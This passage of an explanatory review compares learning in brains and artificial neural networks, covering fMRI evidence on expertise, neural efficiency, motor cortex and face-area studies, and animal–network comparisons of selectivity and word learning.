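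Attention patterns did not explain the decline any better. The share of heads that focused on very few tokens rose in the 53-million-weight model and fell in the 106-million-weight one. Heads that spread their attention almost evenly became more common before the decline in the 106-million-weight model, but only after it in the smallest of the three. Even the average size of the weights fell for a time in the 106-million-weight model while its learning was getting worse. No single kind of narrowing explains the decline in all of the models, though different models may lose plasticity for different reasons.

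## What happens in the brain as people become expert?

Practice usually lowers activity in the brain regions that control attention. Activity in other regions doesn't change in a consistent direction, and in motor cortex it has increased in some studies and decreased in others. When researchers tracked neurons in mice learning a task, more of the neurons became selective for the mouse's decision.

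The human studies mostly measure the total activity of a brain region, which doesn't correspond exactly to any of the six quantities the first section defines for networks.

### From controlled to automatic processing

In 1967, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided skill learning into three stages. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do, often by talking themselves through the steps. In the associative stage, they link the steps together and make fewer errors. In the autonomous stage, they need to pay little attention to the skill but keep getting faster at it. For example, an experienced driver can change gear without breaking off a conversation, which a learner may not be able to do.

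In 1977, Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin studied the shift from controlled to automatic processing. Their participants memorised up to four characters and looked for them in a rapid series of displays. In one condition, a target character never appeared as a distractor, and with enough practice the number of characters made little difference to performance. In the other condition, a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next, and extra characters continued to make the search harder. Practice therefore makes a task automatic only if the same input always requires the same response.

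In a further experiment, participants practised for 2,100 trials with one set of letters as targets and another as distractors, and then the sets swapped roles. Performance dropped below its level at the start of the experiment and took nearly 1,000 trials to return to that level. This is good evidence that automatic skills are inflexible, although a direct reversal conflicts with a learned habit more than an unrelated new task would.

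Researchers can also test whether a skill has become automatic by having people do a second task at the same time. According to *Training Willpower*, many such experiments show that a motor skill needs less attention with training. It is therefore reasonable to expect less activity in the brain regions that control attention, but the results don't indicate how activity will change in the regions that carry out the skill.

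### What functional MRI measures

Functional MRI (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, not the electrical activity of neurons. When neurons in a region become more active, blood vessels deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. Blood's magnetic properties depend on how much oxygen it carries, so the scanner can detect the change, which peaks about five seconds after the neurons become more active. Researchers call this the BOLD (blood oxygen level-dependent) signal. *Re-interpreting BOLD signal activation levels* (2014) explains that the signal mostly reflects activity at synapses, where neurons receive input from other neurons.

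An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, typically a few millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. The BOLD signal would look the same for both outcomes in the four-neuron example because the total activity is the same. An ordinary fMRI study therefore can't show that an expert's brain becomes "sparser in its activation patterns", since a weaker signal could mean that fewer neurons are active, that the same neurons are less active, or that they are active for a shorter time.

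Many studies report the size of the active area, which depends on a threshold. Suppose 100 voxels have responses spread evenly between 0.5% and 1.5%, and researchers count the 50 that are above 1%. If practice lowers every response by 0.25 percentage points, only 25 remain above the threshold. The active area seems to have halved, although every voxel changed by the same amount and none stopped responding.

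### Less activity in control regions

In 2005, Chein and Schneider combined a meta-analysis of earlier imaging studies with their own experiment. They concluded that learning draws on a general network of frontal and parietal regions, and that activity in this network falls with practice across different kinds of task.

A comparison with a control group supports this. In *Integration and segregation of large-scale brain networks during short-term task automatization*, some of the 137 participants practised rules that linked stimuli to responses, while the control group did a simple memory task. Response times fell by 6.4% in the practice group and 3.5% in the control group. Activity in the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks fell only in the practice group. Activity in the default-mode network, which is usually most active at rest, rose in both groups, but more in the practice group.

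Meta-analyses don't all agree, however. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* found only decreases after memory training, all in frontal and parietal regions. Three earlier meta-analyses had found both increases and decreases. The newer one covered only healthy adults with an average age under 65, which may explain some of the difference.

Practice can also affect one part of a task more than another. In *Practice Induces Function-Specific Changes in Brain Activity*, van Raalten, Ramsey and colleagues (2008) used a memory task to separate taking in information from choosing a response. Practice lowered the activity linked to taking in information, but not the overall activity linked to choosing a response.

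An apparent increase in activity can be misleading too. In *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice*, the signal was weaker for a practised task than for a new one in nine regions and stronger in three. In those three, the new task had pushed activity below its resting level, so the stronger signal after practice was a return towards rest.

A fall in brain activity doesn't always go with better performance. In *Characterizing Behavioral and Brain Changes Associated with Practicing Reasoning Skills*, Mackey, Miller Singley and colleagues (2015) gave people reasoning training and then tested them on two tasks they hadn't practised. Compared with a control group, the trained group had less activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex during both tasks, but showed evidence of improvement on only one.

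In a 2005 review, Kelly and Garavan distinguished several patterns of change in brain activity. Activity may simply fall or rise. It may be redistributed, so that control regions do less and task-specific regions do more, or reorganised, so that different regions take over. In redistribution, the control regions support a beginner's performance until the skill no longer needs them. Surgeons fit this pattern. In *Investigating the impact of mental rehearsal*, novices performing a keyhole-surgery exercise had more prefrontal activity than experts, but less in two motor areas.

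### Tetris and neural efficiency

The idea that skilled brains do less work also comes from research on intelligence. In 1988, Haier and colleagues found that people who did better on a reasoning test used less glucose in their brains while taking it. They suggested that good performers may use "a limited number of brain circuits and/or fewer neurons", as quoted in *The Brain as a Distributed Intelligent Processing System*. This became known as the neural efficiency hypothesis.

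Haier and colleagues then tested whether practice has a similar effect. In 1992, they measured glucose use in eight young men before and after four to eight weeks of daily practice at Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. Scores rose more than sevenfold, while glucose use fell in regions near the surface of the brain. The men who improved most had the largest falls in several areas. The falls are surprising because the men were playing a faster game by the end. However, the sample was small, and the second scan may have been less stressful than the first, which could also have reduced glucose use.

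Later evidence for the neural efficiency hypothesis is mixed. *Intelligence and neural efficiency* (2009) reports that most early studies supported it, but that later ones found contradictory results or effects that depended on sex, task type and complexity, and brain area. *Neural Efficiency in Athletes*, a systematic review of sport research, also describes early support followed by conflicting data.

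Some of the disagreement may come from how hard the task is for each person. In *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands*, people with higher intelligence scores had less brain activity when everyone worked on problems of the same difficulty, but the difference disappeared when the problems were matched to each person's ability. This evidence is only moderately strong, because the group differences wouldn't have passed a stricter statistical test. But it fits a review of research on fencers and karate athletes, *Application of Electroencephalography (EEG) in Combat Sports*, which associates neural efficiency with easy to moderately demanding tasks. An expert's brain may be less active mainly because the expert finds the task easy.

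### Does practice shrink activity in motor cortex?

The primary motor cortex, or M1, sends movement commands to the spinal cord. *Extended Practice of a Motor Skill Is Associated with Reduced Metabolic Activity* (Picard, Matsuzaka and Strick, 2013) describes ten monkeys trained on reaching tasks for roughly one to six years. In some tasks the monkeys reached for targets as they appeared, and in others they reached from memory.

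At the end of training, five monkeys performed a visually guided task and five performed one from memory, while their brains absorbed a radioactive form of sugar. Uptake in the arm area of M1 was high in the first group, but in the second it was about as low as in monkeys that only licked for a reward. However, when Picard and colleagues recorded several hundred neurons with electrodes, average firing rates were similar in both tasks. M1 therefore seemed to need less input to produce the same output when the monkeys worked from memory.

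The study compared two well-practised tasks rather than taking measurements before and after practice. All the monkeys had trained for a long time, so practice alone can't explain the difference, though uptake was also lower in those that had trained for longer. The firing rates matter more for the broad-to-narrow pattern. They weren't lower, so lower energy use in a region doesn't necessarily mean that fewer of its neurons are active.

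It also doesn't mean the region has stopped contributing to the skill. Ohbayashi and Picard (2026), in *Gradual consolidation of skilled sequential movements in primary motor cortex*, trained monkeys on several sequences and then injected the primary motor cortex (M1) with a drug that blocks the production of proteins needed to store memories. In one session, a monkey performed sequences it had practised for 42, 151 and 357 days. It made more errors on all three, but its visually guided reaching did not get worse, so the drug hadn't simply impaired movement. The effect was smaller for sequences the monkeys had practised more, and they recovered after two or three days of further training. M1 was therefore still helping to store the skill after almost a year.

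In humans, most of the evidence on very long practice comes from comparing experts with other people. *The Roles of the Cortical Motor Areas in Sequential Movements* reports that professional musicians have weaker or more focused activity in M1 than amateurs and non-musicians when they perform sequences. Some researchers infer that experts need fewer neurons, but *Experts bodies, experts minds* notes that others attribute the difference to lower attention or an easier task. Musicians might also have differed from other people before they began to practise. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* reports that professional musicians and elite gymnasts have more grey matter in M1 than people without their training, so a less active region isn't necessarily smaller.

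Shorter periods of practice give conflicting results. In 1995, Karni and colleagues had people practise a finger-movement sequence daily. By the fourth week, the practised sequence activated a larger area of M1 than an unpractised one, and the difference lasted several months. *Efficient foot motor control by Neymar's brain* contrasts this growth over weeks with the decrease that Picard and colleagues found over years. The contrast suggests that the active area might first expand and then shrink.

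That explanation can't account for everything, because other studies lasting about five weeks found no growth. In *Reduced Motor Cortex Activity during Movement Preparation*, Wright, Holmes and colleagues (2012) taught ten non-musicians a scale on the guitar and found weaker electrical signals over motor areas just before movement in week 5 than in week 1. Berlot, Popp and Diedrichsen (2020) designed a study to check earlier claims about learning finger sequences and published their plan in advance. They found that activity fell in premotor and parietal regions, and they found no change in M1. The published plan makes this the more reliable test of the two, and Karni's result should probably carry less weight than it once did.

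| Evidence | Practice | What researchers measured in or over motor cortex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karni and colleagues | 4 weeks | Active area, fMRI | Larger |
| Berlot and colleagues | 5 weeks | Strength and pattern of activity, fMRI | No change |
| Wright and colleagues | 5 weeks | Electrical signal before movement | Weaker |
| Picard and colleagues | About 1–6 years | Sugar uptake | Lower for memorised tasks |
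| Picard and colleagues | About 1–6 years | Firing rates | Similar in both kinds of task |

### Growth followed by partial return

Measurements of brain structure do support a rise followed by a fall. In 2017, Wenger and colleagues scanned 15 right-handed people up to 18 times while they practised writing and drawing with their left hands for seven weeks. Grey matter in M1 grew for the first four weeks and then shrank partway back, although the participants kept practising and improving. A study with scans only before and after training could easily have missed this.

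Wenger and colleagues explain the pattern with the expansion–renormalisation model. As *The learning-relative hemodynamic modulation of cortical plasticity* describes it, learning first creates new synapses and increases the brain's response. The brain then selects an efficient circuit, and activity returns partly or completely to its original level.

The model resembles the broad-to-narrow pattern, but it starts from an already organised brain, so learning creates the broad stage. *Compensatory Relearning Following Stroke* describes the expansion of motor maps, the areas of cortex that control particular movements, as a temporary "learning mode". It suggests that keeping a map expanded might make the next skill harder to learn. If so, shrinking the map would preserve flexibility instead of reducing it.

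Changes in structure don't prove that activity follows the same course. In *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses*, a curve that levels off fitted the changes in activity across most of the motor cortex better than one that reverses direction. Grey matter can also decrease simply because people stop practising. *Changes in Gray Matter Induced by Learning* found that it grew while people learned to juggle and receded when they stopped, whereas the decrease in Wenger's study occurred during continued practice.

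### The dispute over the fusiform face area

Expertise in recognising objects can increase brain activity. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to most other objects. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named it in 1997 and argue that it is specialised for faces. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues argue that it helps people tell apart similar objects of any kind they know well, and that it responds strongly to faces because nearly everyone knows them well.

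In 1999, Gauthier and colleagues trained people to recognise "Greebles", a family of invented objects, and found that the fusiform face area's response to them increased. A year later, they reported stronger responses in this area to cars in car experts and to birds in bird experts. Critics replied that Greebles look somewhat like faces. In 2004, Grill-Spector, Knouf and Kanwisher found that activity in the area predicted whether people would identify a face, but not whether car experts would identify a car.

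Experts' brains may also respond more strongly to their favourite objects because they find them more interesting and pay them more attention. Harel and colleagues reported in 2010 that the additional activity in car experts extended well beyond the face area, and largely disappeared when the task drew their attention away from the cars. But in 2012, McGugin and colleagues used higher-resolution scans and found that people who were better at recognising cars had stronger responses to them even in highly face-selective parts of the region. A 2019 meta-analysis by Burns, Arnold and Bukach also favoured Gauthier's view.

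Gauthier and Kanwisher disagree about whether the area has one function or several. If Gauthier is right, becoming an expert on cars adds a function to the area. On Kanwisher's view, expertise can raise activity there through attention, without changing what the area is for. Neither account predicts that an expert's visual regions will become less active.

### Individual neurons in learning mice

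Following individual neurons avoids many of these problems. In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Subnetworks Are Equally Selective during Decision-Making and Emerge Simultaneously*, Najafi, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) trained mice to judge whether a series of clicks and flashes was faster or slower than 16 per second, and to answer by licking a left or right spout. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps turn sensations into actions, using a protein that glows when neurons are active. They followed three mice from novice to expert over 35 to 48 sessions.

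To measure a neuron's selectivity, they compared its activity before left and right choices. Let $AUC$ be the probability that the neuron is more active on a randomly chosen trial of one kind than on a randomly chosen trial of the other. Its selectivity is then

$$2\,|AUC - 0.5|$$

which is 0 if the activity gives no clue to the choice and 1 if it always separates the two. An $AUC$ of 0.6 or 0.4 gives a selectivity of 0.2. The researchers counted a neuron as choice-selective if its value differed significantly from what they got after shuffling the trials.

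The share of choice-selective neurons tripled during training. About 5% of neurons would pass the test for selectivity by chance, so the true increase was probably larger. A classifier using the whole population's activity also became better at predicting the mouse's choice, and did so earlier in each trial. Its accuracy rose with the mouse's performance (correlations of 0.55 to 0.60). Differences in licking, running or the number of correct trials didn't explain the improvement.

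The neurons also became less likely to fluctuate together. If $N$ neurons each have random variation $\sigma^2$, and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variation in their average is

$$\sigma^2 \left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{N}\right)$$

With 100 neurons, lowering $\rho$ from 0.04 to 0.02 reduces the variance of their average activity from about $0.050\sigma^2$ to $0.030\sigma^2$. Even small correlations therefore limit how much information a group of neurons can provide. To test whether weaker correlations fully explained the classifier's improvement, Najafi and colleagues combined neurons' activity from different trials, which removed the shared fluctuations. The classifier still improved with training, so individual neurons must have become more informative as well.

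Selectivity increased in this region, as the broad-to-narrow pattern predicts, but it did so because more neurons came to signal the choice. Still, typically only 13% of excitatory neurons and 16% of inhibitory ones were detectably selective just before the choice. The classifier did nearly as well with only the most selective neurons as with all of them. This shows where the information was but doesn't establish which neurons the mouse relied on. The researchers acknowledge that the region's selectivity may also have come from elsewhere in the brain.

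There is evidence in humans as well as mice that learning makes brain activity more informative. In 2013, Wiestler and Diedrichsen found that after several days of practice, fine patterns of fMRI activity distinguished finger sequences more accurately, while average activity either stayed the same or fell.

### From diffuse to focal activity in childhood

Children's brains also change because they are growing, so development can't simply be treated as long practice. *Brain Development, XII* describes an early comparison in which children activated a larger volume of prefrontal cortex than adults when they had to hold back a response. Such comparisons can't rule out other differences between the age groups, so Durston and colleagues also scanned the same children at different ages in a study published in 2006. Activity became less diffuse as the children grew older. It decreased in dorsolateral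 prefrontal cortex, but became stronger and more focused in ventral prefrontal regions related to performance.

Mark Johnson's theory of interactive specialisation attributes such shifts to competition between brain regions. Regions start with broad, overlapping functions. As they exchange signals and compete for tasks, each comes to respond to a narrower range of inputs. On the alternative "maturational" view, a region starts to perform a function when its own tissue has matured, and interactions with other regions matter less.

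Johnson expects activity to become more focused as regions become more selective, but a selective area can also grow. In 2007, Golarai and colleagues found that the face-selective area on the right side of the brain was considerably larger in adults than in children. Increasing selectivity and a shrinking area therefore need separate evidence.

Children's brain activity can look more diffuse than it is. If each child uses a small area in a slightly different place, averaging their scans produces one large, faint area. Children also tend to respond more slowly and make more mistakes than adults, so differences in activity may reflect how hard they find the task.

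Head motion is a further problem because children move more in the scanner. In 2012, Satterthwaite and colleagues showed in 456 young people that movement makes nearby regions seem more strongly connected and distant ones less so. This could look like the well-known developmental finding that short-range connections weaken with age while long-range ones strengthen. The problem is best documented for scans taken at rest, so it weakens claims about connections more directly than it weakens Durston's finding about activity during a task.

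### Does "efficiency" explain anything?

Researchers often explain lower activity by saying the brain has become more efficient. Poldrack (2014), in *Is “efficiency” a useful concept in cognitive neuroscience?*, objects that this only redescribes the result. In a later talk, *Improving the validity of brain-behavior associations*, he compares it to explaining a Toyota Prius's low fuel use by saying the car is efficient. Explaining it would require saying that the car captures energy that would otherwise be lost as heat.

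An expert's BOLD signal may be weaker because the brain finishes the task sooner. Suppose a group of neurons fires 20 times a second for one second in a novice, and 30 times a second for half a second in an expert. That is 20 firings in the novice and 15 in the expert, so the expert's signal would be weaker even though the neurons fire faster. For events this short, fMRI can't distinguish a change in firing rate from a change in duration. Practice nearly always makes people faster, so this problem affects much of the evidence on control regions.

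Taylor, Rastle and Davis (2014), in *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies*, propose a partial solution. They distinguish neural effort, which should vary with response time, from neural engagement, which should not. In their study of reading aloud, differences they attributed to engagement remained after they corrected for response time. Researchers could apply the same correction to practice studies, but it might also remove a real effect of learning, because responding faster is part of being skilled.

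Another difficulty is that learning alters the shape of the brain as well as its activity. Poldrack noted in an earlier paper that nobody knew how this affects the imaging signal. Researchers are also still discussing what the signal means. Theriault et al. (2023) hypothesise that it may reflect a fast but wasteful way of using glucose, which supports signalling in very thin nerve fibres. If they are right, a weaker signal could mean a change in how neurons get their energy as well as in how much they do.

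Defenders of neural efficiency can reply that the concept is meaningful if researchers define efficiency separately from activity. *Evaluating a neural-efficiency account*, a 2026 study of preschool children, defines it by how the brain organises and uses its resources, not by the overall amount of activation. Under this definition, a weaker signal alone is not enough to support the hypothesis.

The monkey experiment comes closest to providing such evidence, because Picard and colleagues measured both sugar uptake and firing rates. Similar firing with less uptake is efficiency in the ordinary sense of more output per unit of input. The experiment doesn't show how practice produces the change. In comments published by MIRM, a research institute in Pittsburgh, Strick suggested stronger synapses, inputs that arrive closer together in time, or more finely tuned inputs. Only the last would clearly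 be a form of specialisation.

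## Where does the comparison with brains hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for the results of learning. When animals and networks learn the same task, their internal activity often changes in similar ways, and networks have correctly predicted some of the animals' mistakes. The comparison is much weaker as an explanation of why practised tasks take less effort, because the usual loss function doesn't penalise activity and most networks have nothing like the brain's control regions. Studies that compare the two directly mostly measure selectivity, the information carried by a group of neurons, and division of labour, and don't track the activation ratio.

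### Monkeys and networks learning the same objects

Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, trained three adult monkeys to tell apart eight objects, including an elephant, a chair and a car. The 800 training images showed the objects at different sizes, positions and angles, on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers then recorded activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the brain's system for recognising objects, and compared it with activity in three untrained monkeys. During the recordings, both groups simply looked at new images of the same objects.

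To model this learning, the researchers used 13 image networks, already trained on large collections of photographs, as substitutes for an adult brain. They searched each network for the layer that best matched the untrained monkeys' IT cortex and found a suitable one in 11. They then trained these 11 networks on the monkeys' images, using three training methods and many settings. Of the 660 resulting networks, 208 were as accurate as the trained monkeys.

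| Measure | Trained monkeys compared with untrained | Share of the 208 networks with a similar change |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of single recording sites | 63% higher | 80% |
| How closely activity groups images by object | 41% higher | 61% |
| How well a classifier can identify the object from the activity | 23% higher | 36% |

Only 59 networks (28%) matched the monkeys on all three measures, so a network can become as accurate as a monkey without changing internally in the same way. The monkeys' median selectivity rose by 0.019, with a wide confidence interval (0.008 to 0.029), so networks with quite different increases could all count as similar to the monkeys.

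In the trained monkeys, IT activity also carried more information about an object's position and size, although the monkeys had never needed to report either. The researchers detected no such increase for rotation. The 59 best-matching networks predicted these changes more accurately than the others did. This test is more convincing because the researchers hadn't used these changes to choose the networks.

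Selectivity increased in these results, which supports one part of the broad-to-narrow pattern. But IT cortex also became more informative about several properties at once, so it didn't narrow to a single function. DiCarlo gives a reason to expect this in MIT Alumni Association's *How visual learning happens in the brain* (2026): "You wouldn't want your whole visual system to become an elephant detector".

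Most of the learning also seems to have happened outside IT. A classifier using the untrained monkeys' IT activity could identify the objects as accurately as the trained monkeys did. It needed only about half as many recording sites when it used the trained monkeys' activity instead. This resembles the shrinking number of neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia. However, although fewer sites would be enough to identify the objects, the monkeys' brains may not have relied on fewer.

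The main weakness of the larger study is that its trained and untrained monkeys were different animals. *Neural Correlates of Category Learning in Monkey Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing the same two monkeys before and after they learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs. A classifier could identify the category more accurately from their neural activity after training, which makes it less likely that the larger study's results came from differences between individuals.

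### Mice and networks with the same early training

In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025) used networks to predict what mice would do. In each trial, a mouse smelled the same odour twice, for either 2 or 5 seconds each time. It earned water by licking after the second odour if the two durations differed, and had to refrain from licking if both were short. The researchers trained networks of 128 units on a simulated version of the task. The units fed their activity back to each other, so the networks could keep track of time.

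Mice normally start with both kinds of rewarded trial, short–long and long–short, before they encounter unrewarded trials. Networks that started with only short–long trials learned to respond after any long odour. In the full task, this made them respond too early on long–short trials, and further training did little to correct it.

The researchers then gave four mice the same restricted start. These mice made the same mistake and were significantly less accurate after eight days than 16 mice that had started with both kinds of trial. Licking after any long odour still gives the right result on 75% of trials, which may explain why the habit was hard to break.

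The networks also predicted what well-trained mice would do in unfamiliar trials. A mouse that had learned to lick only when two odours differed in duration should hold back after two long odours, but both the networks and the mice responded. Both also responded to a single odour lasting 10 seconds. The researchers tested only three mice this way, but a successful prediction about new behaviour is better evidence than a resemblance found afterwards.

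Activity in the networks and the mice was also similar. The researchers recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex, a region the mice need for this task. After the better early training, three directions accounted for more of the variation in activity, in both mice and networks. A classifier trained to read elapsed time from activity in one kind of trial also made fewer errors on the others. The animals that adapted better had activity with fewer dimensions, which doesn't fit the idea that narrowing makes a learner inflexible.

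Some of the difference in recorded activity, though, could reflect how well the mice were performing at the time rather than how they had started. The mice with the better start received their electrodes once they were over 70% correct on the full task, while the other mice received theirs before they began it.

### Why higher selectivity is weak evidence of similarity

A network can match an animal's rise in selectivity without working in the same way. Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and Latham, in *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, studied a small circuit that learns by gradient descent to sort stimuli into categories A and B. They measured the selectivity of each neuron in the middle layer as

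$$S = \frac{D_{between} - D_{within}}{D_{between} + D_{within}}$$

where $D_{between}$ is the average squared difference in the neuron's activity for two stimuli from different categories, and $D_{within}$ is the same for two stimuli from one category. If a neuron's activity is 1 and 2 for the stimuli in A, and 5 and 6 for those in B, then $D_{between}$ is 16.5, $D_{within}$ is 1 and $S$ is 0.89.

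Average selectivity rose in every circuit that learned the task, but a circuit's settings determined how its neurons responded as a group. In some circuits, neurons that came to respond more to A responded less to B, and about equal numbers preferred each category. In others, neurons that responded more to A also responded more to B, and most preferred the same category. Researchers have found the first pattern in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and mice, and the second in monkeys' parietal cortex.

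The gradient shows how both patterns can arise. For each stimulus, it pushes neuron $i$'s activity by an amount proportional to

$$w_i \, (z_{target} - z)$$

where $w_i$ is the neuron's output weight, $z$ is the circuit's output and $z_{target}$ is the correct output for that category. Suppose the targets are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. If the output starts at 0.5, the errors are 0.3 and -0.2, so the neuron's responses to A and B move in opposite directions. If the output starts at 0.1, the errors are 0.7 and 0.2, so both responses move in the same direction, but the response to A moves further. The neuron becomes selective in both cases.

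Which pattern appears depends on the circuit's activation functions, learning rates and starting weights, and on the number of stimuli. The conflicting results from animals therefore don't require different learning rules in different brain regions. The mathematical analysis applies to very wide circuits, in which each weight changes only slightly, as in the "lazy" training that can come before grokking. It may not cover learning that reorganises a circuit more thoroughly.

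More recent recordings fit the uneven pattern better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in area TE, part of monkeys' IT cortex, became more selective mainly by responding more distinctly to one of two categories. This fits the model, but the model can produce either pattern, so the finding doesn't show that the brain uses gradient descent.

### Faces and objects

Networks can also develop a division of labour that resembles the brain's. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, asked whether separate brain regions for faces, such as the fusiform face area, help with recognition. Networks trained only on faces or only on objects did poorly on the other category. Networks trained on both learned both tasks well and developed largely separate pathways for them, without being designed to do so.

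MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the network's early processing stages were shared and its final stages included components dedicated to faces, as in the brain. Kanwisher, one of the researchers, argues that the brain has a separate system for faces because separation is an optimised solution.

Her argument would be weak if training on any two tasks produced the same separation. The researchers therefore also trained networks on food and cars, for which the human brain doesn't appear to have a similar specialisation. These networks showed less separation, according to a talk abstract on World Wide, a website for scientific seminars. The face result shows that separation can arise without a built-in face system, but it can't rule out that brains have one.

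In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) found individual units that prefer faces in a network whose weights they had randomly shuffled. Finding such units therefore doesn't show that training created a specialised system. Researchers need to explain why separate groups of units come to support different tasks.

Networks can also reproduce some effects of experience on face recognition. People recognise upright faces better than upside-down ones, and usually recognise faces from their own racial group better than faces from other groups. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on between 2 and 300,000 images of white adults. They tested each network by calculating the probability that it would rate two photographs of the same person as more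 similar than two photographs of different people.

This probability was only 0.016 higher for white faces than for Asian faces in networks trained on fewer than 10 images, but 0.175 higher in networks trained on 10,000 to 99,999 images. Recognition of Asian faces also improved, but much less, and performance on upside-down faces soon stopped improving. The networks specialised by improving unevenly, without losing abilities they already had.

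Children also become better at recognising upright faces while their recognition of upside-down ones changes little, so the parallel with human development is reasonable. But human learning also depends on age. One study found that exposure to faces from another racial group after the age of 12 didn't remove the usual disadvantage in recognising those faces. Guy and colleagues varied the number of images a network was trained on but not their timing, so their results can't explain an age limit like this.

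### Children's first words

Children and language models differ more clearly in how they learn words. To compare them, researchers must decide when a word counts as learned. The standard method for children is to ask parents which words their child says, and to define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children say it.

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen used a different definition of learning a word, because a language model doesn't choose when to start saying one. They tracked the model's surprisal for each word, which is high when the model gives the correct word a low probability. They counted a word as learned when surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest level. If surprisal starts at 15 bits and falls to 5, the model has learned the word when it reaches 10.

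Word frequency had a far larger effect on the order in which the models learned words than on the order in which children did. Word length, grammatical class and concreteness also affected the models and children in markedly different ways. This makes sense, because a child can see and touch a ball while hearing the word, whereas these models learned from text alone. But some of the difference may come from how the comparison defined learning a word, since a child can understand a word long before saying it.

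The models first learned how often each word occurs and then, roughly, which words follow which. This agrees with the early phase that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia. It helps describe how language models develop, but it isn't evidence that children begin the same way.

### The learning rule

Brains and networks probably use different processes even where they reach similar results. Networks calculate gradients using backpropagation, which sends information about the error backwards through the layers. In the two-weight chain from the theory of progressive differentiation, the first weight changes in proportion to $w_2(s - a)$, so its update depends on the second weight and on the error in the final output.

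A synapse probably doesn't have access to all this information. A simple local rule would use only the activity of the two neurons it connects:

$$\Delta w = \eta \, x \, y$$

where $x$ is the activity of the sending neuron and $y$ is the activity of the receiving one. Some biological learning also depends on rewards, but these signals often arrive late and don't say which synapse to change.

Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues cite several proposals for how brain circuits could approximate gradient descent. Other proposals don't involve sending errors backwards. Edmund Rolls and colleagues describe a four-layer network whose neurons compete and whose connections change by a local rule. The rule uses a short-term trace of activity to link successive views of the same object as it moves or turns. If a network like this can learn to recognise objects, finding specialised neurons in the brain doesn't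 show that gradient descent produced them.

Sörensen and colleagues didn't test this, because all three of their training methods used gradient descent. One method imitated the monkeys' feedback by using only the correct object and one random alternative at each step, but networks trained this way were less like the monkeys than the other networks were in which images were difficult for them. A useful follow-up would train networks with local rules on the same images and check whether they also match all three changes in IT cortex.

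### Energy and control

Neurons in the brain use energy when they fire. The usual training loss measures only prediction error, so using fewer neurons doesn't directly lower it. Weight decay doesn't change this, because a network with small weights can still have many active neurons. The activation ratio can fall anyway, as it does in ReLU models, but it rises in SiLU models, so ordinary training doesn't consistently reward low activity.

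To imitate an energy cost, a programmer can add a penalty on activity:

$$L = L_{pred} + \mu \sum_i a_i^2$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\mu$ sets the price. Suppose that a neuron with an activation of 2 lowers the prediction error by 0.01. If $\mu$ is 0.001, the neuron costs 0.004, so keeping it active is worthwhile. If $\mu$ is 0.01, it costs 0.04, so the total loss would be lower without it.

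Bowler and colleagues included a small penalty of this kind in their networks, but most language models don't have one. It would be more informative to compare practice effects in people with those in networks trained with and without the penalty. If activity fell with practice only in the networks trained with the penalty, this would support an explanation based on energy.

A penalty still wouldn't create a separate control system. In people, practice often lowers activity in frontal and parietal control regions, while other regions continue to perform the task. An ordinary transformer sends every token through the same sequence of layers, however familiar the task is, and has no separate part that controls performance only while a task is new.

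A language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers is a closer match, because it can use fewer steps once it has learned the task. But this would reduce how much text the model generates, not necessarily how many neurons are active for each token. It also wouldn't show that a separate part of the network had stopped contributing.

The networks in the monkey study also did not model much of what the monkeys did. After seeing an object, a monkey had to remember it, compare it with two choices and touch one of them. Sörensen and colleagues say there are no suitable models yet of the brain networks that do this. They expect larger changes in those brain networks than in IT cortex. Those networks are also where a control system might become less involved.

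### What researchers can measure

A researcher can record every activation in a network exactly, but most measurements of brain activity in human experts are based on blood flow, which reflects how many neurons fire, how strongly and for how long. The activation ratio counts only how many of a network's units are active. Describing a drop in either measure as a fall in activity makes the evidence from networks and brains seem more consistent than it is.

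Electrodes reduce the problem but don't remove it. Sörensen and colleagues measured the combined activity of several neurons at each recording site. Their main comparison used 159 sites from each group, a tiny sample of IT cortex. To make the comparison fairer, they estimated how many of a network's units carried as much information as one recording site, then sampled the units accordingly.

Researchers could approximate brain imaging by adding up a network's activity over large groups of units. If these totals stayed the same while the activation ratio fell, the network would have become sparser in a way that a brain scanner might miss. Researchers would also need to decide what counts as response time in a standard transformer, because it uses the same number of layers for easy and hard tokens.

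### The order of experience

Networks usually see their training examples in random order, whereas people learn some things years before others. The order matters because a network that learns one thing at a time can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A lecture from Stanford's *Hippocampal models* gives the example that if engineers didn't shuffle the photographs in ImageNet, a network would see one kind of object after another and forget the earlier ones.

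The brain may also shuffle what it learns from. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores recent experiences and replays them mixed with older ones, while the cortex learns slowly. If so, training a network on shuffled data is closer to how brains learn than it seems.

The original order of experience still matters with replay. The mice that started with only short–long trials kept the wrong strategy even when they later saw every kind of trial. The researchers' networks behaved similarly when given the same sequence of tasks. Networks can therefore model the effects of order, and the difference from brains comes from how people usually train them.

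### The case for comparing them anyway

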